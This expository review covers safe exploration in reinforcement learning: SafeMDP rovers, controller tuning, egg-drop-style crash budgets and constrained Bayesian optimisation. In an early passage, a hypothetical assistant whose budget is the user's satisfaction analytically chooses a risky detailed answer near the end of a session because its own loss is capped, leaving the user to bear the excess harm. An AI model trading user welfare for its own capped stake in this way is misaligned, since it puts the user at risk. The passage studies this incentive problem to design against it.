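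An agent with a budget can take large risks even when it knows all the odds. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent that plans perfectly and maximises its expected winnings, and show that its attitude to risk depends on its budget and on how many rounds remain. With a large enough budget, it picks the option with the highest average payoff. When the budget is small and many rounds remain, it tends to put survival first. When the budget is small and the run is nearly over, it gambles, because it can't lose more than it has.

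Their example is a computer assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If this reaches zero, the user leaves. The assistant can give three kinds of answer:

- A vague answer always adds 1 point.
- A moderate answer adds 10 points with probability 0.9 and otherwise costs 20, for an average of 7.
- A very detailed answer adds 10 points with probability 0.95 and otherwise costs 100, for an average of 4.5.

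Suppose the assistant has 10 points and one answer left to give. It loses only those 10 points in either kind of failure, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points from the moderate answer and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points from the detailed one. It therefore gives the detailed answer, and the user bears any loss beyond the 10 points.

With many answers still to give, the same assistant becomes cautious. It can give 11 vague answers to bring its budget safely above 20, where a failed moderate answer no longer ends the conversation. Alternatively, it can risk one detailed answer followed by one vague one, which gets it there 9 rounds sooner and so gains about 63 points, at 7 points per round. The gamble carries a 5 per cent chance of losing all future points, so it is a bad one if those total more than about 1,260, or 180 rounds' worth. This rough figure agrees with the calculations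 of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in which the agent avoids the gamble once the number of remaining rounds exceeds a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200.

Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 points to 1,000 does not prevent the last-minute gamble, because the assistant still loses only the 10 points it has. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalising bad outcomes is ineffective in such cases, and that the designer should instead reward the outcomes of another action that never leads to the bad outcome. In the example, the assistant prefers the vague answer if it is worth more than 9 points. This remedy also fails when every available action can lead to the bad outcome.

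Their conclusion holds because they deduct every penalty from the agent's budget. A termination penalty is added on top of the budget, so the budget doesn't cap it. In the example, a penalty above 160 points for driving the user away would make the vague answer the best choice. But such a penalty discourages ruin in general, and is the same whether the user who leaves is mildly annoyed or has suffered serious harm.

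## How a rover widens the region it knows to be safe

Unlike an agent with a budget, which can learn from a few bad choices, a planetary rover may damage itself the first time it tries to climb too steep a slope, and nobody is near enough to help. Radio delays are so long that NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover can travel 20 metres before it receives new instructions. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause's *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* presents SafeMDP, an exploration algorithm for such a rover. The rover has a map divided into cells and knows which cell each move leads to, but it can measure safety only where it is. Its operators give it a small region they know to be safe, and it explores outwards from there.

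### From one measurement to three metres

Each cell has a safety value, and a cell is safe if its value is at or above a threshold. A cell's safety margin is its safety value minus the threshold. To certify cells it has not visited, the rover needs some assumption of continuity. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the safety value is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most a constant L per metre.

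Suppose L is 0.1 per metre and the rover measures a margin of 0.3. In the worst case the margin falls to zero 3 metres away, so all the ground within 3 metres is safe. If the measurement could be too high by 0.1, the true margin may be only 0.2, so the rover certifies only the ground within 2 metres.

The rover can then drive to the edge of the certified ground and measure again. Suppose the margin actually falls by 0.05 per metre in one direction, so that the limit is 6 metres away. With exact measurements, the rover certifies 3 metres from the start, then another 1.5, then 0.75, halving the remaining distance each time. If its lower bound is always 0.01 below the true margin, it stops at about 5.8 metres. With exact measurements on a map of 1-metre cells, it stops at 5 metres, because the margin there is 0.05, which is enough to certify only half a cell.

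### Predictions with a known uncertainty

Real measurements are noisy, and several may be relevant to the same cell. SafeMDP combines them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value at every point and gives a standard deviation for the uncertainty of each prediction. The designer supplies a kernel, a formula for how similar the values at two points tend to be, given the distance between them.

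Suppose the rover initially predicts a margin of 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the margins at two points d metres apart is e^(−d²/200). It then measures a margin of 1 with negligible noise. Each lower bound below is the predicted margin minus two standard deviations.

| Distance from the measurement | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
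|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 m | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 5 m | 0.88 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| 10 m | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.98 |

The lower bound reaches zero at about 4.7 metres, so the rover can treat the ground as safe up to that distance. In SafeMDP, the Gaussian process supplies bounds for cells already in the safe set, and the Lipschitz constant extends those bounds to cells outside it.

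### Getting there and back

The rover repeats five steps:

1. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the margin in every cell. It keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far, so a certified cell stays certified.
2. It lists every cell that it can certify from a lower bound somewhere in its current safe set, after subtracting L times the distance.
3. It adds a listed cell to the safe set if one move leads there from the current safe set and the rover can return through listed cells.
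4. It looks for safe cells where a measurement as high as the upper bound would certify at least one new cell. These cells are called expanders. It chooses the expander whose bounds are furthest apart.
5. It drives there by the shortest safe route, takes a measurement and starts again. It stops when it has no expanders left, or when the bounds of every expander are within a chosen distance ε of each other.

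Suppose a safe cell has a margin between 0.05 and 0.25, and the nearest uncertified cell is 2 metres away. A margin of 0.25 would certify ground up to 2.5 metres away, so the safe cell is an expander. If the nearest uncertified cell were 3 metres away, measuring the safe cell could not enlarge the safe set, and the rover would go elsewhere. Choosing the most uncertain expander gets the most information from each measurement, but it can send the rover on long drives across ground it already knows.

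The return test in step 3 works backwards from the safe set. Suppose the rover is on top of a ledge. It can drop down to cell B but can't climb back up, and the only way home from B is through cell C and then cell D. The rover first marks the listed cells from which it can reach the safe set in one move, in this case only D. It then marks C, from which it can reach D in one move, and finally B. All three cells have a route home, so the rover may drop off the ledge. If D is not on the list, the rover marks nothing and stays on the ledge, even if B is safe. The same test would keep the cart out of the steep-sided ditch.

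### What the rover's guarantee covers

Turchetta and colleagues prove two results that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. First, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. Second, after a finite number of measurements, its safe set includes every cell that it could certify, step by step from the start, if it knew the margins in its safe set to within ε. The safe set also contains only cells that the rover could have certified if it had known those margins exactly. Halving ε raises the theorem's upper bound on the number of measurements at least fourfold.

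The proof requires a correct L and a starting region whose cells are all safe and connected by safe routes. The measurement noise must be bounded and average out to zero. The designer must also know a limit B on how rough the safety function is, relative to the kernel. Finally, the confidence bounds must be √β standard deviations from the prediction, where

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

t is the number of measurements so far, and γ is the most information that t measurements could give about the safety function.

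This formula gives such wide bounds that a rover following the theorem exactly would be safe but probably useless. Even if γ were only 1, a δ of 0.05 would put the bounds about 90 standard deviations from the prediction at the first measurement and almost 490 by the 525th. In the example in the table, 90 standard deviations would lower the bound at 1 metre from 0.80 to about −8, and the rover would never leave its starting region.

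### A crater and a hill

In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which by their formula puts the bounds only 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction. They used a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with cells 1 metre across, compared with 20 metres in Moldovan and Abbeel's work. The area included a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave.

The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees to be cautious, so a safe move could climb at most 47 centimetres. Safety depended on the direction of travel, because the rover could descend slopes that it couldn't climb. The researchers therefore treated each move as an extra state between two cells and applied the same algorithm to the enlarged map. The Gaussian process modelled the height of the ground, and the rover calculated each move's safety from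 the difference in height between the two cells.

They compared the full algorithm with four alternatives, running each for 525 rounds or until its first unsafe move.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Full algorithm | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe moves |
| No search for expanders | Made no unsafe moves but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return test | Soon reached a cell with no safe route to its next target |
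| No safety limit | Drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the safety limit, the return test and the search for expanders each do something the others cannot. The comparison is weak evidence for the theorem because the test covered one area and the researchers tuned the kernel until the rover was both safe and able to explore. They also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process's bounds and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders.

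### Tuning a quadrotor

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015. Like SafeMDP, SafeOpt starts from options known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to certify others. It does not need the tests of reachability and return because it is for problems in which an agent can try any certified option at any time, as in a bandit problem.

Tuning a flight controller is a problem of this kind, because a learning algorithm that tries bad settings can crash the aircraft. The settings are numbers, such as how strongly the controller corrects an error in position, and engineers usually finish tuning them by hand on the real machine. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. They started with settings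 that were safe but performed poorly. The algorithm modelled performance as a function of the settings and tried only settings whose performance was above a safe threshold with high probability. They report that this improved the controller quickly and safely without human help.

Suppose a setting of 1.0 scores 5 points above the threshold, and the score changes by at most 10 points per unit. Then all settings from 0.5 to 1.5 are safe, and the algorithm can try 0.5 and then 1.5 without trying anything in between. A rover would have to cross the ground between two such points. But this method protects the quadrotor only if settings that risk a crash score low. A setting that scores well on average but sometimes brings the aircraft close to a wall could still meet the threshold.

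### Ground that makes the rover slip

SafeMDP's rover always ends up in the cell it drives towards, but on sand or ice a rover may slide into a different cell. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to random movement. It assumes that the robot knows the probability of each outcome but still has to learn which places are safe.

Their return test accepts a cell only if some move gives the robot a chance of getting closer to home and no chance of leaving the certified cells. The algorithm repeats the test on the remaining cells until it removes no more, so a slip always leaves the robot in a cell that also passes, and it can try again. If each attempt has a 35 per cent chance of success, the robot has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The algorithm applies a similar test on the way out, because a robot that aims for a safe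 cell may land in the one next to it.

In the first experiment, the robot moved in the intended direction with probability 0.35 and otherwise slid diagonally to either side. Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials on eight simulated maps, and their robot reached its goal without a violation every time. A robot using an earlier method that ignored slipping entered unsafe ground in 65 per cent of trials, even though the researchers had let it check its next intended cell and change its route.

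Zero risk was possible here because each move had only three outcomes, all known to the robot. In the second experiment, the robot could end up anywhere within a range around its target. Tracking every safe set would have taken too much computation, so Shinde and colleagues dropped the return test and approximated the risk of each move. They also tightened the safety threshold by L times half the longest step, because the margin can dip between two safe points. Over 425 runs, their robot reached the goal safely in 70 per cent, entered unsafe ground in 6.8 per cent, and did neither in the remaining 23 per cent. With the earlier method, the robot reached the goal safely in 42 per cent of runs and entered unsafe ground in 50 per cent.

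If the robot narrowed its confidence bounds slightly whenever it ran out of places to go, it succeeded in 88 per cent of runs and had violations in 9.9 per cent. This is sensible if someone is willing to accept the extra risk, but it means the robot accepts weaker evidence of safety whenever it doesn't have enough to continue.

The same approach can help a robot arm push past containers of unknown weight. Shinde and colleagues treated the unpredictable effects of each push as random movement, and counted a container as unsafe if it tipped more than 18 degrees. In 55 simulated trials, an arm that ignored the randomness exceeded this limit 51 per cent of the time. Their method reduced this to 3.6 per cent, or to zero if the arm assumed more randomness, although its success rate then fell from 82 to 76 per cent. They also tested the method on a real arm, which pushed past Pringles cans filled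 with rocks and foam in two arrangements without tipping any too far.

### When the vehicle can't stop at once

A rover can stop in any cell, so it may enter a cell as soon as it has certified that cell as safe. The cart has momentum, so it must be able to stop within the track it has certified. If it has certified only the next metre and can brake at 2 m/s², its stopping distance, v²/(2a), limits its speed to 2 m/s. If it also needs half a second to process each measurement before braking, the limit falls to about 1.2 m/s.

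The cart may also be unsure how well its brakes work. Yang and colleagues study how much an agent can safely explore when it knows the constraint but has to learn the dynamics. Their agent's model gives a set of possible next states for each state-action pair. A feasible zone is a set of these pairs. Each pair in the zone respects the constraint, and every next state it could lead to has at least one action that forms a pair in the zone. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s with one metre of track left, full braking can be in the zone, but coasting cannot.

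A larger zone lets the agent collect more data, which improves the model. With a better model, the agent can rule out some of the bad outcomes that had kept combinations out of the zone, so the zone can grow again. Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between expanding the zone and improving the model until it can do neither, a point they call an equilibrium.

To find the largest zone for a given model, the algorithm scores each combination by how soon the agent could be forced to violate the constraint. The score is γⁿ if the worst possible outcomes lead to a violation after n steps even when the agent takes the best actions, and 0 if the agent can avoid a violation forever. The combinations that score 0 make up the zone.

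To improve the model, the algorithm first replaces each set of possible outcomes inside the zone with the outcome the agent observed. It then uses Lipschitz continuity to rule out outcomes elsewhere. Suppose the cart brakes fully for one second at 3 m/s and slows to 1 m/s. It has never braked from 4 m/s, and its model allows any final speed between 1 and 4 m/s. If a difference of 1 m/s in the starting speed can change the final speed by at most 1.5 m/s, the final speed can't be more than 2.5 m/s. This reduces the distance the cart must allow for stopping from 4 m/s.

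Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks, that the model never becomes less certain, and that the process ends at an equilibrium if there are finitely many states and actions. Finding every outcome that can be ruled out is NP-hard, so their practical algorithm uses a simpler test that may miss some. Their first test resembles a cart between two edges, with whole-number positions, speeds and accelerations. Although the agent knew the exact dynamics only near the centre at low speed, it found the entire feasible zone in eight rounds. It found only 52 per cent of the zone with a simulated pendulum, and 96 per cent with a vehicle steering around an obstacle. The agent never violated the constraint in the three tests.

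Even the equilibrium may leave out safe states, because data from inside the zone may not be enough to determine what happens outside it. For the pendulum, the researchers can't tell whether this or the simpler test caused the missing 48 per cent.

### Choosing the wrong constant

All these guarantees depend on a constant that the designer has to supply. If the rover assumes that the margin falls by at most 0.1 per metre but it can actually fall by 0.2, then after measuring a margin of 0.3 it will treat the next 3 metres as safe when only 1.5 are sure to be. If the cart assumes that a difference of 1 m/s in starting speed changes the final speed by at most 0.5 m/s, it concludes that braking for a second from 4 m/s will slow it to 1.5 m/s or less. With brakes of 2 m/s², it actually slows only to 2 m/s.

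The length scale of a Gaussian process, which sets how quickly correlation falls with distance, involves the same risk. Doubling it in the earlier example would increase the certified distance from 4.7 to 9.4 metres without any new evidence about the ground.

A designer who isn't sure of the constant could choose a large value to be safe, but this can prevent the agent from exploring at all. Yang and colleagues tried several values in their first test, in which the true constant was 1.73.

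| Assumed constant | Share of the feasible zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10 per cent made the agent need ten rounds instead of eight, and one of 16 per cent stopped it almost immediately. The agent found the whole zone when it already knew the dynamics within a radius of 2 units, but only 0.44 per cent of the zone when that radius was 1.

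Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it gradually until the agent can explore a reasonable area, without going below the true value. But the designer doesn't know the true value, so if the agent suddenly explores much more, the constant may be about right or too low. They also describe estimating the constant from existing data by taking the steepest change in each of many samples and fitting a statistical distribution to these maxima. This may work if the data cover the dangerous region, but data from gentle ground can give too low an estimate if the ground gets rougher near the limit.

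A model can be wrong and still keep the agent safe, as long as its worst-case prediction is at least as bad as what actually happens. An agent whose model underestimates its brakes will be too cautious, but it won't drive over the edge.

### Safe ground that the rover never finds

Suppose a second plateau, on the far side of a ravine, is as safe as the one where the rover started. The rover will never certify it, because each measurement certifies a disc of ground that is safe all the way across, and no such disc can extend over the ravine. Even if the operators told the rover that the far plateau was safe, it would have no safe route there.

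SafeOpt has the same limitation, even though it doesn't have to travel between settings. If the best settings for a quadrotor are separated from the initial ones by settings that would make it crash, the algorithm will find only the best of those on the initial side. Yang and colleagues note that an agent would have to start again inside the other region to explore it, which means somebody must already know a safe starting point there.

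A region can be out of reach even when a safe path leads to it. If the margin along a narrow pass is 0.05 everywhere and L is 0.1, each measurement guarantees safety only within half a metre, so a rover on a map with 1-metre cells can't take the first step. Shinde and colleagues point out that coarse maps require more caution for this reason, while fine ones take more computation. If a few crashes are acceptable, a robot could instead find the limit by crossing it.

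### Larger maps and more dimensions

The computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements makes it take about eight times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a local average. To estimate the margin in a cell, the rover averages the measurements within a fixed distance of that cell, called the bandwidth. It stores running totals for each cell, so a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells and takes the same time to process no matter how many came before.

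Part of the uncertainty in this average comes from noise and shrinks with more measurements. The rest, L times the bandwidth, remains however much data the rover collects, because the measurements come from places where the margin may be different. With the settings for the researchers' 400-cell test map, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after 100, and never less than 0.08. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the rover therefore needs more measurements than it would with a Gaussian process.

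They prove that their rover, like SafeMDP's, stays safe throughout its run with probability at least 1 − δ. Their rover also collects rewards once it has finished exploring, and they prove that its policy is close to the best one within the safe region. The second guarantee is weak at their settings. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, but the theorem allows a loss of slightly more than 16.

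Murali and colleagues' method explored a height map of Mars in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes. Their method had no violations and SNO-MDP had one. They also report that their method certified almost three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. But they describe the map as a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 can't be a count of separate safe cells. The version of SNO-MDP they used also stops enlarging its safe set early if it calculates that the best policy lies inside, so some difference in size is expected.

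They used the same L of 0.08 for Mars as for their randomly generated maps. Since they set the limit at a slope of 29 degrees, they were assuming that level ground and unsafe ground are always at least seven cells apart. A crater with a sharp rim would break that assumption, and the theorem would not apply.

Even with faster updates, the number of combinations to track grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A map with 20 cells along each side has 400 cells, but a controller with six settings and 20 possible values for each has 64 million combinations, and the local average needs running totals for each one. In the worst case, the computing time of Yang and colleagues' method for improving the model grows with the cube of the number of state-action combinations, so a grid twice as fine in all six dimensions would multiply that time by more than 260,000. They suggest that neural networks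 could represent the feasible zone and the model without listing every combination, but they have not yet tested this. Their proofs for the exact algorithm also would not automatically cover a network's errors.

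## How a robot finds a limit when it may crash only a few times

An agent that can survive a few crashes does not always need the rover's assumption that safety changes gradually from place to place.

### Ten trials and one unknown limit

Suppose a robot has power settings numbered from 1 upwards. The lowest setting that makes it fall over is unknown, and every higher setting also makes it fall. The robot has ten trials to find that lowest setting for certain, and its designer permits a fixed number of falls.

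If the robot may fall only once, it has to start at setting 1 and go up one setting at a time. If it skipped to setting 2 and fell, the fall would not show whether setting 1 was safe, and testing setting 1 would risk a second fall. Ten trials therefore cover ten settings.

With ten trials and two permitted falls, the robot can skip settings, because after a first fall it can still go back and test the skipped ones in order. It can start at setting 10. If it falls, it has nine trials left, just enough to climb from 1 to 9. If it stays upright, it can jump to 19, because a fall there would leave eight trials for the eight settings from 11 to 18. Each later jump is one setting shorter than the last, so if the robot keeps staying upright, its tenth trial is at setting 55.

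Let L(n, k) be the number of settings that n trials and k falls can cover. The first trial divides the range in two. After a fall, n − 1 trials and k − 1 falls must cover everything below, and after a success, n − 1 trials and k falls must cover everything above. So

L(n, k) = L(n − 1, k − 1) + 1 + L(n − 1, k),

and L is zero when there are no trials or no permitted falls. Boardman (2004), in *The Egg-Drop Numbers*, studies the same problem with eggs and a tall building, and proves that the solution is C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. This sum counts the possible records of a run. With ten trials and at most two falls, there is one record with no falls, 10 with one and 45 with two. The first means that no setting makes the robot fall, and each of the other 55 identifies a different setting as the lowest dangerous one.

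| Permitted falls | Settings covered in 10 trials | First setting tried | Trials needed for 1,000 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| 3 | 175 | 46 | 19 |
| 4 | 385 | 130 | 13 |
| No cap | 1,023 | 512 | 10 |

On a range of 1,000 settings, a robot with no cap on falls halves the remaining range each time and may fall in all ten trials. Allowing two falls instead of one saves 955 trials, and allowing a third saves only 26 more. *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (Papadopoulos, 2026) gives a rule for choosing each trial. With n trials and k falls left, the robot goes L(n − 1, k − 1) + 1 settings above the highest one known to be safe, where L(n, k) is the largest number of settings that n trials and k falls can cover. The paper also gives a fast way to calculate how many trials a range needs. Ten falls and 290 trials are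 enough for 10¹⁸ settings.

A robot with two limits to find needs more failures than a robot with one. Cao, Chen and Miller point out in *Egg Drop Problems* that an agent allowed one failure can use it to locate one limit but then has none left for the other. With two failures allowed, the agent has to move up each scale in small steps, one scale at a time.

Real robots rarely fit this puzzle. Their settings interact, so engineers cannot rank them from safest to most dangerous, and a setting that works once may fail the next time. Researchers therefore use statistical models.

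### A crash that returns no measurement

Engineers often tune robots with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. A crash disrupts this because it ends the trial before it produces a meaningful score. Many engineers enter a bad score by hand, so they are again guessing how large a penalty should be. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs no score for a crash.

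The method uses two models. One predicts performance and learns only from successful trials. The other predicts a quantity that the designer believes causes crashes, such as motor current. The robot is assumed to crash when this quantity exceeds an unknown threshold c. A successful trial provides a measured current, which must be below c, while a crash shows only that the current was above c by an unknown amount.

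The method estimates the threshold c from the same data. The threshold must be higher than any current measured in a successful trial, and crashes make high values less likely. For example, if nearby successes suggest that a setting draws about 110 amps and the robot crashes there, a threshold of 130 amps fits the data badly. The method picks the most probable value, given the results and its initial assumptions.

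The probability that a new setting succeeds is then Φ((c − μ)/σ), where c is the threshold, μ is the predicted current, σ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With a threshold of 112 amps, a predicted current of 108 amps and a standard deviation of 4 amps, the probability is 84 per cent.

The method scores each setting by multiplying this probability by the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the setting would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. It then tries the setting with the highest score. Suppose a robot is learning to jump. A setting with an expected improvement of 3 cm and a 95 per cent chance of success scores 2.85, one with 5 cm and 50 per cent scores 2.5, and one with 10 cm and 30 per cent scores 3. The method picks the third, so it will try a setting that will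 probably cause a crash if the expected improvement is large enough. It does not count crashes. Until a trial succeeds, it ignores performance and tries the setting most likely to work.

### Fifty jumps

Marco and colleagues tested the method on Solo, a light four-legged robot that had to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps need more current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut the motors down, and the robot lands badly. The method tuned four settings (the initial stiffness and damping of the knees and hips) and modelled the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors.

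The researchers report ten crashes at high stiffness settings over 50 trials. Between trials 12 and 34, the robot mostly made high jumps and sometimes crashed. Afterwards, the method moved to safer settings and lower jumps. The best jump came on trial 26. When the researchers repeated it ten times, the robot reached an average height of 0.784 metres and drew 104.5 amps. The method estimated the threshold at 112.3 amps, which engineers could use as a safety limit in later experiments.

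Engineers tuning the same robot by hand had reached 0.65 metres. Marco and colleagues report an improvement of 34 per cent, which is correct if measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 metres. Measured from the ground, the improvement is 21 per cent. The result shows that the method can work on a real machine, but it comes from one robot and one task, and the researchers did not independently measure the threshold.

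They also ran simulated tests of 100 trials each, in which about half of all settings led to a crash. Their method found better settings than three ways of penalising crashes by hand, though it still crashed in 21 to 31 per cent of trials. In the one test where they could run SafeOpt, which allows no failures, it never crashed, but it also never left its initial safe region.

### Spending a budget of crashes

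An engineer with ten spare legs for a robot needs a method that tracks how many more failures are allowed. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that adjusts the permitted risk after every trial according to the number of failures and trials left.

Their method sets a required probability of success, ρ, which moves between 0.01 and 0.99. It converts ρ to a position z on the normal curve, so that ρ = Φ(z), and after each trial adds

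(2.33 − z) · F/b − (2.33 + z) · b/(2t),

where F is 1 if the trial failed and 0 otherwise, b is the number of failures left and t is the number of trials left. The first term makes the method more cautious after a failure, especially when few failures remain. The second gradually makes it bolder, especially when it has many failures left and little time to use them. The table shows the new value of ρ if it was 50 per cent before the trial and 50 trials remain.

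| Failures left | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 45% | 64% |
| 2 | 48% | 87% |
| 1 | 49% | 99% |

When ρ is above 50 per cent, the method considers only settings whose probability of success is at least ρ, which keeps the search close to earlier successes. When ρ is 50 per cent or less, a low probability of success counts against a setting but does not rule it out, so the method can jump to an unexplored region and perhaps find a better safe area there. If the method has more failures left than trials left, it takes as much risk as the rule allows. This makes sense if unused failures are worth nothing, but an engineer who has to pay for each broken leg would prefer fewer failures.

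The budget is also less strict than it sounds. After the last permitted failure, the method requires every trial to have at least a 99 per cent chance of success. Over 50 more trials, that allows up to a 39 per cent chance of another crash, even if the model's probabilities are correct.

Marco and colleagues compared their method with EIC and PESC, which do not take the failure budget into account. They allowed 100 trials and ten failures, stopped EIC and PESC after ten failures, and repeated each test 50 times. In the table, loss is the gap between the best safe score found and the best possible score, and successes are out of the 100 planned trials.

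| Method | Loss, 6 settings | Successes, 6 settings | Loss, 10 settings | Successes, 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIC | 0.33 | 68 | 0.75 | 15 |
| PESC | 0.14 | 61 | 0.74 | 16 |
| With a failure budget | 0.09 | 90 | 0.70 | 28 |

With six settings, the budget method clearly beat EIC, but its lead over PESC in loss was small enough to be due to chance. With ten settings, all three methods did poorly, and the budget method averaged 28 successes. A run that completes all 100 trials within the budget of ten failures has at least 90 successes, so most of the budget method's runs must have stopped early or exceeded the budget.

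It is also hard to tell how much the budget rule contributed, because the method's search is new too. The search looks for settings where the predicted performance is likely to cross a level close to the best possible. In a test with six settings and no constraints, this search alone had a loss of 0.02, compared with at least 0.34 for four standard methods. A fairer test would give two agents the same search and let only one count its failures.

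The budget method also did better than EIC and PESC at tuning a simulated cart that balances a pole, with up to 15 failures allowed in 100 trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, treats the limited failure budget as a special case of optimisation under constraints and cites two more papers on it from 2022, one of which applies the idea to robots.

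### Which failures a robot needs to know about

So far the robot has been looking for the best settings, but it may already have a controller that usually works and need only a filter to block dangerous actions. The filter checks each action against a list of those permitted in the current state and replaces any that isn't on the list with the nearest one that is. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) ask how accurate that list has to be.

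Suppose the cart is 5.75 metres from the edge, moving at 4 m/s, and the controller chooses an acceleration once a second. If the cart brakes at 1 m/s², after one second it will be moving at 3 m/s with 2.25 metres left, exactly enough to stop. With any weaker braking, it would go over the edge. The controller's preferred action is to coast, so the best safe action is to brake at 1 m/s², which is as close to coasting as it can safely get.

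The filter must permit that action and forbid every fatal action at least as close to coasting, from slightly weaker braking up to an acceleration of 1 m/s². Massiani and colleagues call these fatal actions the critical set. An acceleration of 2 m/s² is also fatal, but the list can wrongly permit it without harm because the filter will always brake instead. The list can also wrongly forbid full braking, because the filter doesn't need it here. They prove that, as long as the list includes the best safe actions, the filter behaves perfectly in all viable states if and only if the list excludes the whole critical set.

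The robot therefore needs no separate exploration. If the list wrongly permits a critical action in some state, the filter will choose that action when the robot reaches the state, and the resulting failure will correct the list. But the theorem does not require the robot to fail if its designer already knows enough to exclude the critical set.

The researchers tested this on a toy model of a hovering craft, with one number for its state and one for its thrust. They combined their filter with the learning method from *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019), which reduces failures during learning but guarantees safety only afterwards. They started with a cautious list and ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps each, restarting the craft after each failure. The craft took 196 steps in total and failed four times, the last in episode 15. The final list left out 43 per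 cent of the safe combinations of state and thrust, but the filtered thrust differed from the best safe choice by an average of 2 per cent of the thrust range, and by at most 10 per cent.

When Massiani and colleagues replaced the controller with one that chose its thrust at random, every fatal action in a viable state became critical, and the craft had to learn almost the entire boundary. So a good controller reduces what the robot has to learn about danger. But if the controller is still learning, the critical set changes as it learns, and they leave open how much exploration the robot then needs.

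Designers can also supply examples of failure in advance. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs, and a human expert labels 50 more in each round. If the agent can survive damage, a simple signal may be enough. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) proves that an agent that learns only whether it was damaged can identify every unsafe action in a finite expected time. The damage eventually stops, but the proof does not set a maximum number of failures.

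### When a crash is worth its price

Crashing is a reasonable way to learn when the losses from a crash and a trial can be measured in the same unit, such as hours. Suppose a robot has 1,000 power settings and each trial takes an hour. If each crash requires 20 hours of repairs, the plan with the shortest worst-case time allows three crashes and takes at most 79 hours, with 19 for trials and 60 for repairs. If repairs take 100 hours, the best plan allows two crashes and takes at most 245 hours. If they take 1,000 hours, the robot should raise the power one setting at a time and crash at most once.

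Each repair must also restore the robot to its original condition. If every fall weakens its legs, the limit it finds on the third fall is lower than the one it started with. For this reason, Boardman's puzzle assumes that surviving a drop does not weaken an egg.

Marco and colleagues give industrial drilling as an example of acceptable failure, because faster drilling may be worth a few broken drill bits. Their example of unacceptable failure is a self-driving car that could kill someone. One failure is also too many for the Mars rover, which can try only what other evidence already shows to be safe.

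A low estimated risk may not be enough in such cases. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a method that limits the probability of failure during learning. Its agents still failed when the researchers set this limit to zero, mainly because the neural network that estimated the risk was inaccurate early in training.

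## How a learner keeps violations low when costs are unknown

A budget of ten crashes limits the damage over a robot's whole learning period, but not the risk of each attempt. A designer may prefer to limit that risk directly, even though nobody yet knows how dangerous each action is. Theorists model this problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward.

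### A limit on average cost

The agent learns over K episodes of H steps each, and every episode starts afresh. Each action brings a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1, which depend on the state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most a limit τ. It knows τ from the start but has to learn the rewards, the costs and the transition probabilities.

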